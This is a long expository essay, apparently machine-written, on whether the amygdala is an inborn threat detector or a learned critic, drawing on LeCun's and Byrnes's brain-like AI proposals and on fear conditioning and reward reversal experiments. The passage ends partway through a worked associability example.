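# The amygdala as a learned critic, and hardwired evaluators in brain-like AI

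## The question and the terms it needs

The amygdala is a cluster of small brain regions deep in each temporal lobe. The German physiologist Karl Friedrich Burdach named it in 1822, from the Greek for "almond", according to the review *Role of the Amygdala in the Complex Relationship Between Sleep and Anxiety*. Popular accounts usually present the amygdala as an inborn detector of danger. On a competing view, it learns which sights, sounds and smells predict good or bad outcomes, using training signals from more rigid circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus.

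Two proposals for brain-like artificial intelligence (AI) disagree on this. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) sketches an artificial agent with a module, called the intrinsic cost, that scores the agent's discomfort at each moment. The module is hardwired, so training never alters it, and LeCun likens it to the amygdala. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the amygdala, starts out sending signals that are useless to the animal and improves only by learning. He places the fixed scoring mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

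LeCun and Byrnes both want a fixed evaluator and a learned one, but they disagree about which of the two the amygdala is. LeCun's remarks support both views. He lists "instinctive fears" among the things a robot's fixed module would measure, but a later passage of his paper, which Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, attributes fear to brain structures that resemble the agent's trainable part. Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from how many facts about brain and behaviour he has explained using his assumption. Neither a one-line comparison nor a series of successful explanations can settle what the amygdala does. Experiments on the amygdala might, and understanding them requires some anatomy and a little learning theory.

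### The parts of the amygdala and their connections

Anatomists count about 13 nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) in the amygdala and do not fully agree on how to group them. Four groups are enough for this report: basolateral, central, medial and cortical.

In *What is the amygdala?*, Larry Swanson and Gorica Petrovich (1998) compared the parts of the rat amygdala with their neighbours to work out what kind of tissue each part is. The central and medial parts are dense with cells that make GABA, a transmitter that inhibits other cells. A continuous band of such cells runs from the striatum, a large structure under the cortex that helps to select actions, into the central part and then the medial part. In the basolateral and cortical parts, the long-range cells seem to use glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, as those in the cortex do. Swanson and Petrovich found the basolateral part the hardest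 to classify. They concluded that "amygdala" is an old name for a collection of pieces of cortex and a piece of striatum, and that the whole is "neither a structural nor a functional unit". If they are right, the answer to whether the amygdala is inborn or learned may differ for each part.

Signals about a sound reach the basolateral part of the amygdala from the cortex and from the thalamus, which relays sensory information. Kate Wassum (2022), in *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making*, describes two-way connections between the basolateral part and the cortex, and one-way connections from the basolateral part to the striatum and the central part. The central part also receives signals about the state of the internal organs. *Sensorimotor Modulation of Mood and Depression*, a review, calls the central part the amygdala's major output channel, with connections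 to the hypothalamus and lower brainstem. *The amygdala between sensation and affect*, a review of research on pain, states that neither the central nor the medial part sends fibres directly back to the cortex.

Smell signals take another route, through the main olfactory bulb, the brain's first station for odours, to most of the cortical part. The medial part receives input from the accessory olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the vomeronasal organ. In many animals, this second smell organ detects chemical signals from other animals. *Neural pathways of olfactory kin imprinting and kin recognition in zebrafish* traces the pathway from the medial part to the medial hypothalamus, where it helps guide sexual, social and defensive behaviour.

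The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, governs hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. Petrovich, Canteras and Swanson (2001), working on rats, describe three sets of nuclei in its medial zone that appear to control innate reproductive, defensive and feeding behaviour. Most of the amygdala's cell groups send fibres to these sets of nuclei. On this description, the amygdala modulates behaviours that the hypothalamus already controls.

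The periaqueductal gray (PAG), lower down in the midbrain, is a column of cells around a fluid-filled channel. It organises defensive reactions such as freezing and flight, and relays signals about harm. In a 1991 chapter cited in *The amygdala: vigilance and emotion*, M. S. Fanselow called it a "coordinator of action" in fear and anxiety.

The amygdala also receives signals from the brainstem and hypothalamus, as *Amygdala: Neuroanatomical and Morphophysiological Features* notes. A descending fibre can carry a command to freeze, while an ascending one can carry the signal that a shock has just occurred. Only the ascending signals could train the amygdala, and a wiring diagram alone does not show whether they do.

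### Reward, value and teaching signals

The learned view takes its terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise the total reward it can expect in future. A reward function scores what is happening now. In animals, inborn drives such as pain and hunger provide this score. A value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. For example, the rustle of a sweet wrapper has value to someone who has learned that the rewarding taste of sugar usually follows it.

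The critic is the part of a learning system that estimates value, as distinct from the part that selects actions. LeCun's agent has one too, and it learns to predict the future readings of the fixed cost module. (He counts discomfort where most of the field counts reward, so his signs are reversed.)

A critic needs a teaching signal, which is any signal that tells a learning circuit what its output should have been, or how wrong it was. The standard one for a critic is the temporal-difference error:

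error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the critic's value for the situation the animal is leaving, and V(next) is the critic's value for the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the critic predicted and negative when it is worse.

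Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food worth 10 points, after which the trial ends. Let γ be 0.9, let every value start at zero, and let the critic correct each value by half of the error.

- On the first trial the change from tone to light produces no error, because the critic expects nothing from either. The food produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of the light rises to 5.
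- On the second trial the light itself produces an error: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The value of the tone rises to 2.25 before any food has appeared on that trial. The food now produces an error of only 10 − 5 = 5, and the light's value climbs to 7.5.
- After many trials the light is worth 10, the tone is worth 9, and the errors have shrunk to nothing. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

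Value spreads backward in time, from the food to the light to the tone, although the reward function scored only the food. If a shock worth −10 replaces the food, the same arithmetic produces a learned fear of the tone.

In supervised learning, the teaching signal specifies the correct output, as when a piano teacher names the right note after a pupil plays a wrong one. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward, like applause at the end of the piece, and the pupil has to find out by trial and error which notes earned it. In a brain, supervision could mean a separate teaching signal for each output, say one for freezing and another for salivating, while a reward is a single number for everything at once. Byrnes builds on supervised learning, and his basic unit in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised July 2024) is a circuit that learns to predict a "ground-truth" signal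 arriving a fraction of a second later.

A critic falls somewhere between the two. Its only outside signal is reward, but it trains much like a supervised learner, with r + γV(next) as its target. Part of that target, V(next), is the critic's own guess about the next situation.

The kind of learning the amygdala does cannot be inferred from its anatomy alone. Taniguchi and colleagues use Kenji Doya's hypothesis, which assigns supervised learning to the cerebellum, reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia (which include the striatum), and unsupervised learning, the discovery of patterns without a teacher, to the cortex. The amygdala is made of both cortex-like and striatum-like parts, so it has no obvious place in this scheme. Byrnes departs from the scheme because he suspects that striatal cells do a form of supervised learning.

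### Four hypotheses about the amygdala

The first is that the amygdala is an inborn threat detector, with circuits that recognise certain dangers without training and trigger defences. The usual evidence comes from damaging or silencing the basolateral part. Wassum reports that this severely disrupts both the acquisition and the expression of conditioned fear but has little effect on general measures of reward-seeking, which is how the amygdala got its reputation as the seat of fear. But conditioned fear is fear of something harmless, such as a tone, that experience has paired with harm. These experiments therefore link the amygdala to threat without showing that any of the detection is inborn.

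Alternatively, the amygdala is a critic in the sense above, which learns to estimate the value of good outcomes as well as bad. Wassum's answer to the missing effect on reward-seeking is that an animal can keep approaching food out of habit, without estimating the food's current value. A lesion could therefore abolish the estimate and leave the behaviour looking normal.

The amygdala could also signal general salience, meaning that its cells respond to whatever is important or surprising without distinguishing good from bad. A salience signal resembles a prediction error with the sign removed, so an unexpected pellet and an unexpected shock would both come out as 10. The recordings are consistent with both salience and value, since Wassum cites some basolateral cells that signal unsigned errors and others that signal positive or negative ones.

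The last hypothesis is a mixture, in which different parts of the amygdala, or different cell types within one part, do different jobs. Given Swanson and Petrovich's work, this is hardly just a compromise. But it can fit almost any result unless we specify in advance which cells do what.

### Three things "innate" can mean

A good deal of the quarrel over inborn fear comes from running together three claims that can be true or false separately.

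An inborn trigger is a stimulus that an animal recognises without having learned to. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised January 2026) gives the example of a mouse that runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a sign of a diving bird. An inborn output is a response, such as freezing, that the animal can produce without practice. Its trigger may be entirely learned. A rat that freezes at a tone after a few shocks has learned to fear the tone, but it did not have to learn how to freeze. Inborn learning rules determine how a circuit changes with experience. A circuit can have elaborate inborn rules and an inborn wiring plan and still contain no knowledge of any particular danger.

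Byrnes accepts all three, and he lists fear of heights and snakes among the reactions that evolution has hardwired. He claims that the inborn triggers are in the brainstem and hypothalamus, and that the amygdala has only the rules and the wiring plan. Evidence that mice are born afraid of birds is therefore consistent with his claim, which would be refuted only if cells of the amygdala were shown to hold the detector.

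A circuit can change with experience without being what Byrnes classes as learning from scratch. His example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. It works like a counter with one adjustable number, unlike an evaluator that can acquire thousands of new triggers.

### Four tests

An inborn detector should work at the first encounter, before any learning, whereas a learned evaluator should not. But it is hard to test an animal before it has learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes notes that a three-month-old infant has already had about 4 million waking seconds of experience, and that learning can begin in the womb. A commenter under the post points out a difficulty for Byrnes, which is that cells in the cortex of animals with no visual experience already respond selectively to the orientation of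 what they see. The post allows that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might serve as practice data before birth. That may be so, but it stretches the meaning of "learning" a long way. An experiment can rule out a specific kind of experience, for instance by using laboratory rats that have never met a predator. Even then, a response recorded in the amygdala may have started in a brainstem detector.

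One test is whether the response to a cue changes when the outcome it predicts changes. If a cue that used to predict food now predicts a shock, a value signal should reverse, while a salience signal should stay high because the cue still matters. Letting the animal eat its fill first separates the two signals less cleanly, because a cue for unwanted food loses both value and importance. An inborn detector tuned to the cue itself should respond the same way after either change.

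The learned view requires a teaching signal from outside the amygdala, so we need to know whether acquiring the response depends on a signal from the brainstem or hypothalamus. An experiment can test this by blocking the candidate signal during training, then removing the block and looking for the response. If the response never forms, the signal was necessary for learning. But blocking a pain pathway may also make the shock hurt less, which would reduce learning whatever the pathway's role. The case for a teaching signal is much stronger if the signal also behaves like an error, shrinking as the animal comes to expect the shock.

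One question is whether genetically defined cells have the same triggers in every animal. Researchers can identify the same class of cell in different animals by a gene that is active in it. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that the genome cannot connect a learned pattern to a hardwired reaction, because it cannot specify in advance which cells will store that pattern. If a class of amygdala cells responded to the same odour in every inexperienced animal, that would be serious evidence against learning from scratch in those cells. A class that always produces the same behaviour when experimenters activate it, but responds to different cues in different animals, would fit an inborn output with learned triggers. The comparison needs animals with different histories, because animals from one laboratory usually share an upbringing and can learn the same triggers from it.

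## Tone and shock: how the midbrain teaches the amygdala

Fear conditioning is a laboratory procedure in which an animal learns that a harmless cue predicts harm. Yeh, Ozawa and Johansen (2021) used a typical version in *Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation*. A rat heard tone pips for 20 seconds and received a one-second foot shock with the last pip. The day after three such pairings, the pips alone made the rat freeze, and the time it spent freezing was the measure of its memory.

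Training added only the link from the tone to the freezing. Because the experimenter controls exactly when the shock arrives, the procedure is a good test of whether the amygdala needs a teaching signal from the brainstem or hypothalamus.

### From the tone to the freezing

Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the lateral nucleus, a part of the basolateral amygdala often called the lateral amygdala. Sengupta and McNally (2014) summarise the usual account, in which the main excitatory cells there receive both signals from the thalamus and cortex. Before training, the tone has only a weak effect on these cells, while the shock excites them strongly. If the tone's signal arrives while the shock is exciting a cell, the synapses (connections) that carry the tone's signal to that cell grow stronger.

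This kind of strengthening, which requires activity on both sides of a synapse at once, is called Hebbian plasticity. In the lateral amygdala, it depends on the NMDA receptor, a molecule on the receiving cell. The receptor lets calcium in only when glutamate reaches it and the cell is already excited, so it can detect that the tone and the shock coincided.

After training, the tone can excite the lateral amygdala without any shock. The signal passes to the central amygdala, where some cells in the lateral division constantly inhibit the output cells in the medial division. The incoming signal lifts that inhibition, so the output cells fire and activate the PAG and other brainstem regions that produce freezing and changes in heart rate.

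The Hebbian account is a good outline of fear learning, but it has gaps. *Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala* (Sun, Gooch and Sah, 2020) describes the evidence linking synaptic change in the basolateral amygdala to fear learning as strong, but argues that no mechanism fully explains the changes. In the Hebbian account, the shock excites cells in the lateral amygdala, and this burst of excitation is the teaching signal. The signal might simply indicate that a shock has occurred, or it might depend on whether the animal expected the shock.

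### The Rescorla–Wagner rule and blocking

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from an outcome in proportion to how unexpected it is. Their rule, for each cue present on a trial, is:

change in V = α(λ − total V)

V is the strength with which the cue predicts the shock, and total V is the sum of V over all the cues present. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. λ is the maximum total V that can be learned from a shock of a given strength, so a stronger shock has a higher λ. The part in brackets is the prediction error. It is the temporal-difference error from the previous section without the V(next) term, because the rule treats a whole trial as one step.

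Suppose that α is 0.3, λ is 1, and a rat hears a tone that has never predicted anything.

- On the first trial the error is 1, so V rises by 0.3 × 1 to 0.30.
- On the second trial the error is 0.70, so V rises by 0.21 to 0.51.
- On the third trial the error is 0.49, so V rises by about 0.15 to 0.66.

After ten trials V is about 0.97, and the rat learns almost nothing from further shocks of the same strength. If the experimenter now adds a light to the tone and gives the usual shock, the error is only 0.03, because the tone already predicts the shock. The light gains less than 0.01 on that trial and will never get much above 0.01, however long the training continues. In a rat with no earlier training, the light and tone together would each gain 0.30 on the first trial and eventually reach 0.5. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, which psychologists call blocking, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule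 explains it.

Sengupta and McNally demonstrated blocking in rats that were pressing a lever for food. A frightened rat presses less, so the drop in pressing during a cue measures its fear. Some of the rats first had 12 trials in which white noise was paired with a shock. All of the rats then had eight trials in which the noise and a flashing light came on together before the shock. When the researchers later presented the light alone, the rats that had already learned about the noise feared the light less than the other rats did.

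Every rat had experienced the light with the shock the same number of times, so simple coincidence cannot account for the difference. If the shock excited the lateral amygdala equally on every trial, Hebbian plasticity should have strengthened the light's synapses in both groups. One explanation is that an expected shock excites these cells less. (Another is that the rats stopped attending to the light, since it told them nothing new.)

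A known weakness of the rule is that it describes how animals acquire fear better than how they lose it. When a tone stops predicting a shock, the error becomes negative and V falls back toward zero, as though the rat had never learned anything. But John, Bullock and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction*, point out that animals relearn an extinguished fear much faster than they learned it the first time, so most of the old memory must have survived.

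### Expected and unexpected shocks

Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues (2010), in *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray*, recorded from cells in the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray (PAG) while rats learned that a tone predicted a shock to one eyelid. In both regions, responses to the shock were smaller when the rat expected it. The shock itself had not changed, so a signal that depended only on the shock would have stayed the same.

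Silencing the PAG with a drug weakened the amygdala's responses to the shock but did not abolish them, and the rats acquired less fear of the tone. These two results together are the best evidence in this section for the learned view. The amygdala receives a signal that behaves like an error, and at least part of that signal depends on the brainstem.

A drug is imprecise here because it acts for much longer than the shock lasts, and the PAG also organises defensive behaviour and adjusts sensitivity to pain. For more precision, Yeh and colleagues gave PAG cells a protein that silences them under laser light, then switched the laser on for 1.45 seconds, from just before each shock until just after it. Silencing the dorsolateral PAG, the column toward the upper side, made the rats freeze less to the tone the next day. Rats that received the same light about a minute after each shock froze more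 than rats silenced during the shock, so the effect depended on timing and the light had not simply damaged the cells.

Silencing the ventrolateral PAG, the lower column, had no effect in this experiment, but it increased learning in others that Yeh and colleagues review. They propose that the dorsolateral column sends the teaching signal to the forebrain, while the ventrolateral column restrains learning when a cue has already predicted the shock. The boundary between these functions is not settled, because silencing the lateral column, which lies between the other two, has also increased learning.

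Even with precise timing, silencing the PAG might make the rat feel a weaker shock, which in the rule means a lower λ. But the PAG responds less to an expected shock, which is evidence that it does more than relay pain. *Representation of aversive prediction errors in the human periaqueductal gray* (Roy, Shohamy and colleagues, 2014) reports similar evidence from people. Volunteers learned to avoid pain, and signals in their PAG met the formal conditions that any prediction error must meet.

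### How the central amygdala limits learning

To compute a prediction error, the brain has to subtract the prediction from the signal produced by the shock, so the prediction must act on that signal somewhere. *恐怖記憶の強さを制御するフィードバック機構* ("A feedback mechanism that controls the strength of fear memory"), by Ozawa and Johansen, describes how their group found one place where this happens. In experiments published in 2017, the group studied fibres that run from the central amygdala to the ventrolateral PAG. Researchers already knew that fear conditioning increases this pathway's response to the tone.

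The group first trained rats thoroughly and recorded from the lateral amygdala. Some cells responded less to a shock that followed the tone than to one that came without warning. When the researchers used light to silence the descending pathway during the tone and shock, these cells responded to the expected shock as strongly as to an unexpected one.

They then tested whether this also affected learning. Rats trained with a weak shock reached a plateau, and more training with the same shock did not make them freeze more. A stronger shock did, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts, because it raises λ. Silencing the descending pathway during the second round of training also pushed freezing past the plateau, even though the shock was still weak. Inactivating the lateral amygdala eliminated this extra learning. The researchers could also produce it without manipulating the descending pathway,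 by artificially exciting the lateral amygdala at the moment of the shock.

In the rule, the shock supplies λ and the central amygdala supplies total V. Without total V in the brackets, each trial adds the same 0.3 and learning never levels off. In the experiment, learning moved in the direction the rule predicts, though the results did not show that fear would rise without limit.

The subtraction seems to involve the body's system for dulling pain. Cells in the ventrolateral PAG send fibres to the rostral ventromedial medulla, a region of the lower brainstem that can weaken pain signals in the spinal cord. A tone that predicted a shock activated these cells, but not when the researchers silenced the pathway from the central amygdala. When they silenced the cells during training, learning again continued past the plateau. Ozawa and Johansen conclude that the cells limit learning but are not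 important for freezing.

Ozawa and Johansen found some ventrolateral PAG cells that responded to the tone, others that responded when freezing began, and some that did both. The descending connection from the amygdala to the PAG can therefore carry both a command to act and a prediction that adjusts later learning. Textbooks, by contrast, usually describe the ventrolateral PAG as an output station. *Ventrolateral periaqueductal gray neurons prioritize threat probability over fear output* sets out this standard account, in which the PAG receives estimates of threat from the amygdala and then organises freezing.

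*Midbrain somatostatin-expressing cells control pain-suppression during defensive states* reports that a tone that predicted a shock made mice slower to react to a painful stimulus, so a fear cue dulls pain. Activating one class of cells that runs from the ventrolateral PAG to the medulla abolished this pain relief but left freezing unchanged. These cells work against the damping that Ozawa and Johansen describe, so the route to the medulla contains cells with opposite effects.

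The other complication is how the brain learns when an expected shock does not come. Sengupta and McNally cite experiments with a drug that blocks opioid receptors in the ventrolateral PAG. The drug increased learning from surprising shocks and prevented blocking, as it should if opioids help to dampen an expected shock. But it also impaired learning when an expected shock was omitted. There is no pain signal to dampen on those trials, so the negative error must arise in some other way. Ozawa and Johansen note that expectation also reduces learning about threats that cause no pain, and they suspect that the brain has several feedback mechanisms.

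### Other routes for the teaching signal

If the PAG supplies a teaching signal, stimulating it should be able to replace the shock. Kincheski, Mota-Ortiz and colleagues (2012), in *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*, injected an excitatory chemical into the dorsolateral PAG of rats and put them in a chamber that smelled of amyl acetate, an otherwise neutral odour. At the highest dose, five of eight rats fled and two jumped within the first minute, while none of the rats injected with a salt solution did either. The rats later showed fear of the odour in a different box, although they had never received a shock.

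The stimulation set off a full defensive reaction as well as learning, so it is hard to say which part of the reaction caused the learning. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stimulating the dorsolateral PAG produces fear learning, while stimulating the ventrolateral PAG does not, and that the learning depends on activity in the lateral amygdala. In *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024) report that the PAG influences the amygdala during encounters with predators as well as electric shocks.

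No fibres run directly from the PAG to the lateral amygdala, so the signal has to pass through a relay. Yeh and colleagues looked for it in the midline thalamus, a group of small nuclei near the centre of the brain. They silenced different groups of dorsolateral PAG cells, chosen by where the cells send their fibres. During the shock, silencing the cells that project to the anterior paraventricular nucleus reduced learning, but silencing those that project to the posterior paraventricular nucleus or the centromedial nucleus did not. Silencing the first group after training left the rats' existing fear intact, so these cells contribute to learning the fear but not to expressing it.

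The last step of this route, from the paraventricular nucleus to the amygdala, is still a guess. The same PAG cells also send branches to the hypothalamus and other parts of the brainstem, and Yeh and colleagues say further work must show whether the signal does reach the amygdala this way.

Sengupta and McNally's blocking experiment suggests that the midline thalamus also helps expectation limit fear learning. Before training rats with noise and light together, they injected some with an anaesthetic aimed at the centromedial nucleus. Injected rats with no earlier training learned to fear the light as usual. Those that had already learned about the noise also learned to fear the light, which blocking would normally have prevented. The anaesthetic had removed the effect of expectation without disrupting the effect of the shock. This agrees with Yeh and colleagues' finding that ordinary fear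 learning does not need the PAG's connection to the centromedial nucleus. Sengupta and McNally acknowledge that they do not yet know how the region produces blocking, and their groups contained only seven or eight rats.

Pain signals also reach the amygdala by a more direct route. The parabrachial nucleus, in the brainstem below the midbrain, receives them from the spinal cord and sends them straight to the central amygdala. In *The lateral parabrachial nucleus is actively involved in the acquisition of fear*, Sato, Ito and colleagues (2015) used a drug to silence the outer part of this nucleus in ten mice, then paired a tone with a shock three times. The next day, these mice froze less at the tone than control mice did, but more than they had before it sounded. After the drug had worn off, they learned to fear a new tone as well as the controls did.

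Sato and colleagues checked whether the drug had made the shock hurt less. In separate groups of mice, the drug did not change the strength of shock needed to make the animals flinch, squeak or jump, or their reaction to pressure on the paw. The hot-plate test was less conclusive, because 6 of 12 drugged mice did not jump within the 60-second limit, compared with 2 of 10 and 4 of 9 in the control groups. Overall, this experiment addresses the problem of weakened pain better than the PAG experiments do.

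The group then paired a tone with light that activated the parabrachial fibres inside the central amygdala. The mice later froze at the tone, so activating this pathway can also substitute for a shock. The central amygdala therefore receives its own pain signals and does more than relay what the lateral amygdala has learned. These experiments did not test whether the parabrachial signal shrinks as the shock becomes expected. It could be a pain signal that other circuits convert into a prediction error.

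Dopamine cells in the ventrolateral PAG offer another route. *Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* (Urrutia Desmaison, Sala and colleagues, 2023) reviews work showing that these cells have two-way connections with the central amygdala and respond to the shock less with each pairing, as an error signal should. The review also describes fibres from the cerebellum to the ventrolateral PAG. Activating these fibres while mice learned weakened the resulting fear memories, and inhibiting them made the memories stronger. *Placing prediction into the fear circuit* (McNally, Johansen and Blair, 2011) had already described a distributed circuit as controlling learning in the amygdala, and later experiments have identified more parts of that circuit.

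### The hypothalamus

The evidence for a teaching signal from the hypothalamus is weaker. The most relevant experiment is again by Kincheski and colleagues, who traced the fibres leaving the dorsolateral PAG and found that their main upward target is a group of hypothalamic nuclei concerned with defence. The group's main output to the thalamus and cortex is through one of these, the dorsal premammillary nucleus. When the researchers injected a beta-blocker into this nucleus before training, stimulating the PAG was less effective at teaching the rats to fear the odour. They also cite earlier work in which the same treatment prevented rats from learning to fear a place where they had smelled a cat, and chemical stimulation of the nucleus could replace a predator during training.

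So the hypothalamus can start fear learning, and some kinds of fear learning depend on it. But the beta-blocker experiment had only six rats in each group, and the signal it interrupted had started in the PAG, so the hypothalamus may have been a relay. When researchers stimulated the premammillary nucleus in place of a predator, learning required a working dorsolateral PAG, so it is hard to separate the two regions' contributions.

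*Parabrachial-to-parasubthalamic nucleus pathway mediates fear-induced suppression of feeding in male mice* provides a second piece of evidence, from the back of the lateral hypothalamus. Mice learned to avoid a place where light stimulated fibres from the parabrachial nucleus to this area. Inhibiting a class of hypothalamic cells during training weakened their memory of the place the next day. The inhibition also tended to reduce avoidance during training, so the mice may have found the stimulation less unpleasant.

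Neither study recorded a hypothalamic signal that shrinks as an animal comes to expect harm, or traced such a signal into the amygdala. There is evidence that the PAG produces a signal that shrinks in this way, and partial evidence that this signal reaches the amygdala. Byrnes groups the hypothalamus and brainstem together as the source of the signals that train the amygdala. For fear of shocks, the experiments support the brainstem's role much better than the hypothalamus's.

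### A second learner in the striatum

A shock can also change how the tail of the striatum responds to a tone. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) studied this region in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*. The region lies close to the amygdala and receives fibres from it, but its dopamine comes from midbrain cells that do not supply the amygdala.

The researchers measured activity in these dopamine fibres while 13 mice received five pairings of a tone and a shock. At first the fibres responded strongly to the shock and not at all to the tone. Over the five trials, the response to the shock shrank and the response to the tone grew. In trained mice, a shock without warning produced a larger response than one that followed the tone. When the tone and shock came at unrelated times, the response to the tone did not grow.

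Destroying these dopamine cells before training made mice learn less fear of the tone. Destroying them after training made no difference three weeks later, so the mice did not need them to remember. The lesions did not impair learning to fear the place where shocks had occurred or learning to link a tone with a reward. Dopamine fibres in the neighbouring amygdala survived the lesions. In other mice, inhibiting the fibres during the shock impaired learning, and exciting them during a weak shock increased it.

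The tail of the striatum receives its own error signal, and animals need that signal to learn normally. This is a problem for any account in which the amygdala is the only critic for fear. Inactivating the amygdala also impairs fear learning, however, so both regions contribute. Either they learn in parallel or one depends on the other. The second possibility is plausible because the amygdala sends fibres to the tail.

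Stimulating the PAG or the parabrachial pathway could replace the shock entirely. Exciting the dopamine fibres without a shock, however, produced no fear of the tone, though only four mice were tested. The mice also did not avoid places where the researchers excited the fibres. The dopamine signal seems to strengthen what the amygdala learns from other signals, perhaps those from the pain pathways.

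### Predicting a shock and estimating long-run value

A critic in the full sense estimates all the outcomes still to come, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts only the shock on the current trial. Even a perfect error signal would therefore not be enough to make the amygdala a critic. An amygdala that only predicted the next shock would still show gradual learning, a plateau, blocking and weaker responses to expected shocks, which are all the main amygdala results so far. These results fit Byrnes's short-term predictor at least as well as they fit a critic.

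A critic and a circuit that learns only from shocks can behave differently when one cue predicts another. Suppose a rat has learned to fear a tone, and a light now comes before the tone with no shock. A critic would pass some of the tone's value back to the light, because V(next) is part of its target. If the circuit learned only from shocks, the rat would learn nothing about the light. Animals do come to fear such cues, which is called second-order conditioning, but their behaviour alone does not show which part of the brain is responsible. Kincheski and colleagues tested this kind of learning by returning rats to a box where the animals had met the feared odour, but they did not record from the amygdala.

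After training, the tone excites the lateral amygdala much as the shock did, so Hebbian plasticity could in principle strengthen the synapses for a light that comes just before the tone. The feedback that Ozawa and Johansen found would not contribute to this, because it only reduces the effect of a shock.

The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum looks more like a temporal-difference error, since it moves from the shock to the tone during training, but it is also incomplete. When Zafiri and colleagues left out the shock on half the trials, the dopamine fibres did not respond significantly to its absence, although the formula requires a negative error. The fibres responded only weakly to rewards, and a larger reward made no significant difference. Other midbrain dopamine cells do respond when an expected shock does not arrive, so the brain may divide positive and negative errors between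 separate pathways.

Fear conditioning experiments therefore show that the amygdala learns from signals that begin in the brainstem, and that its predictions weaken those signals. They leave open whether the amygdala estimates value, partly because every outcome was bad. A circuit that tracks only danger and one that tracks value in general would both learn to respond to the tone.

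## Changing rewards: whether the amygdala estimates value

Fear conditioning cannot show whether the amygdala responds to value or to danger, but the reversal test described earlier can. Researchers take a cue that predicts something pleasant, make it predict something unpleasant instead, and check whether the amygdala's response to the cue reverses.

### Images that switch from good to bad

Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, ran this experiment on two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw an abstract image, waited through a short blank interval, and then got a drink, a puff of air in the face or nothing, depending on the image. The monkeys licked the spout when they expected a drink and closed their eyes when they expected a puff. Once the monkeys had learned what followed each image, the researchers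 swapped the outcomes of the good and bad images without warning.

The team recorded from 196 amygdala cells through the original learning and the reversal. About half of them (100) changed their response to an image when its value changed. Of these, 61 fired more when an image predicted liquid and 39 fired more when it predicted an air puff. The same cells showed no change for images that predicted nothing, so the reversal had not simply made the monkeys more alert. The firing also did not just reflect licking and blinking.

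While the image was on the screen, its identity affected the cells about as much as its value did, but during the blank interval value mattered much more. In one cell the paper describes in detail, value accounted for 65% of the variation in firing and identity for 8%.

If the monkeys were using these signals, the cells should have changed no later than the behaviour did. In that cell, the response to one image fell eight trials after the reversal, while the monkey began to blink more after 18 trials and to lick less after 22. Other cells were slower, and on average the cells and the behaviour changed within about one and a half trials of each other, which was not a statistically significant difference. Within a trial, the cells that preferred liquid began to signal value roughly a tenth of a second after the image appeared, early enough to influence the licking.

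This is good evidence against a pure salience signal or a detector tuned to particular images, but weaker evidence that the amygdala computes the value itself. Paton and colleagues acknowledge that another region could compute the value first and pass it on, though that region would have to be even faster. The orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, seems to update about as quickly as the amygdala.

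Of the 61 cells that preferred good images, air puffs excited 34, while liquid excited only 23. We would expect the reverse from the usual account of fear conditioning, in which a cell comes to respond to the tone because the shock already excites it. The pattern may be clearer across many cells. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, found that learning made the population's response to a cue resemble its response to the outcome. When they reversed the outcomes, the response to each cue moved to the cells that represented the opposite kind of outcome, and this shift predicted the change in behaviour.

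A critic also has to put different rewards on a common scale. Paton and colleagues used only one reward and one punishment, so a cell that predicted only liquid would have looked like one that signalled value. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* cites recordings that come closer to showing a common scale. In these, monkeys made economic choices, and amygdala cells coded the subjective value of options that differed in several ways.

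### Surprise of either sign

Other amygdala cells do look like salience cells. According to *The amygdala*, expectation changed some monkey cells' responses to rewards and punishments in the same way. These cells fired strongly at first and less as the monkeys learned what to expect. Such a cell can signal that an outcome was surprising, but not whether to approach or avoid the cue.

Such a signal could still help an animal learn. In 1980 John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals pay more attention to a cue, and so learn about it faster, when its consequences have recently surprised them. They called this changeable readiness to learn about a cue its associability. The Rescorla–Wagner rule in the previous section has a fixed learning rate, and a common hybrid of the two theories lets associability vary it:

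change in V = κ × A × (R − V)

next A = η × |R − V| + (1 − η) × A

R is the reward on this trial, V is the reward that the cue predicts, and A is the cue's associability. The constant κ sets the overall speed of learning, and η sets how closely associability follows the latest surprise. The vertical bars remove the sign of the error, so a pleasant surprise and an equally large disappointment raise associability by the same amount.

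Suppose a cue has long predicted one drop of juice, so V is 1 and associability has fallen to 0.1. Let κ and η both be 0.5.

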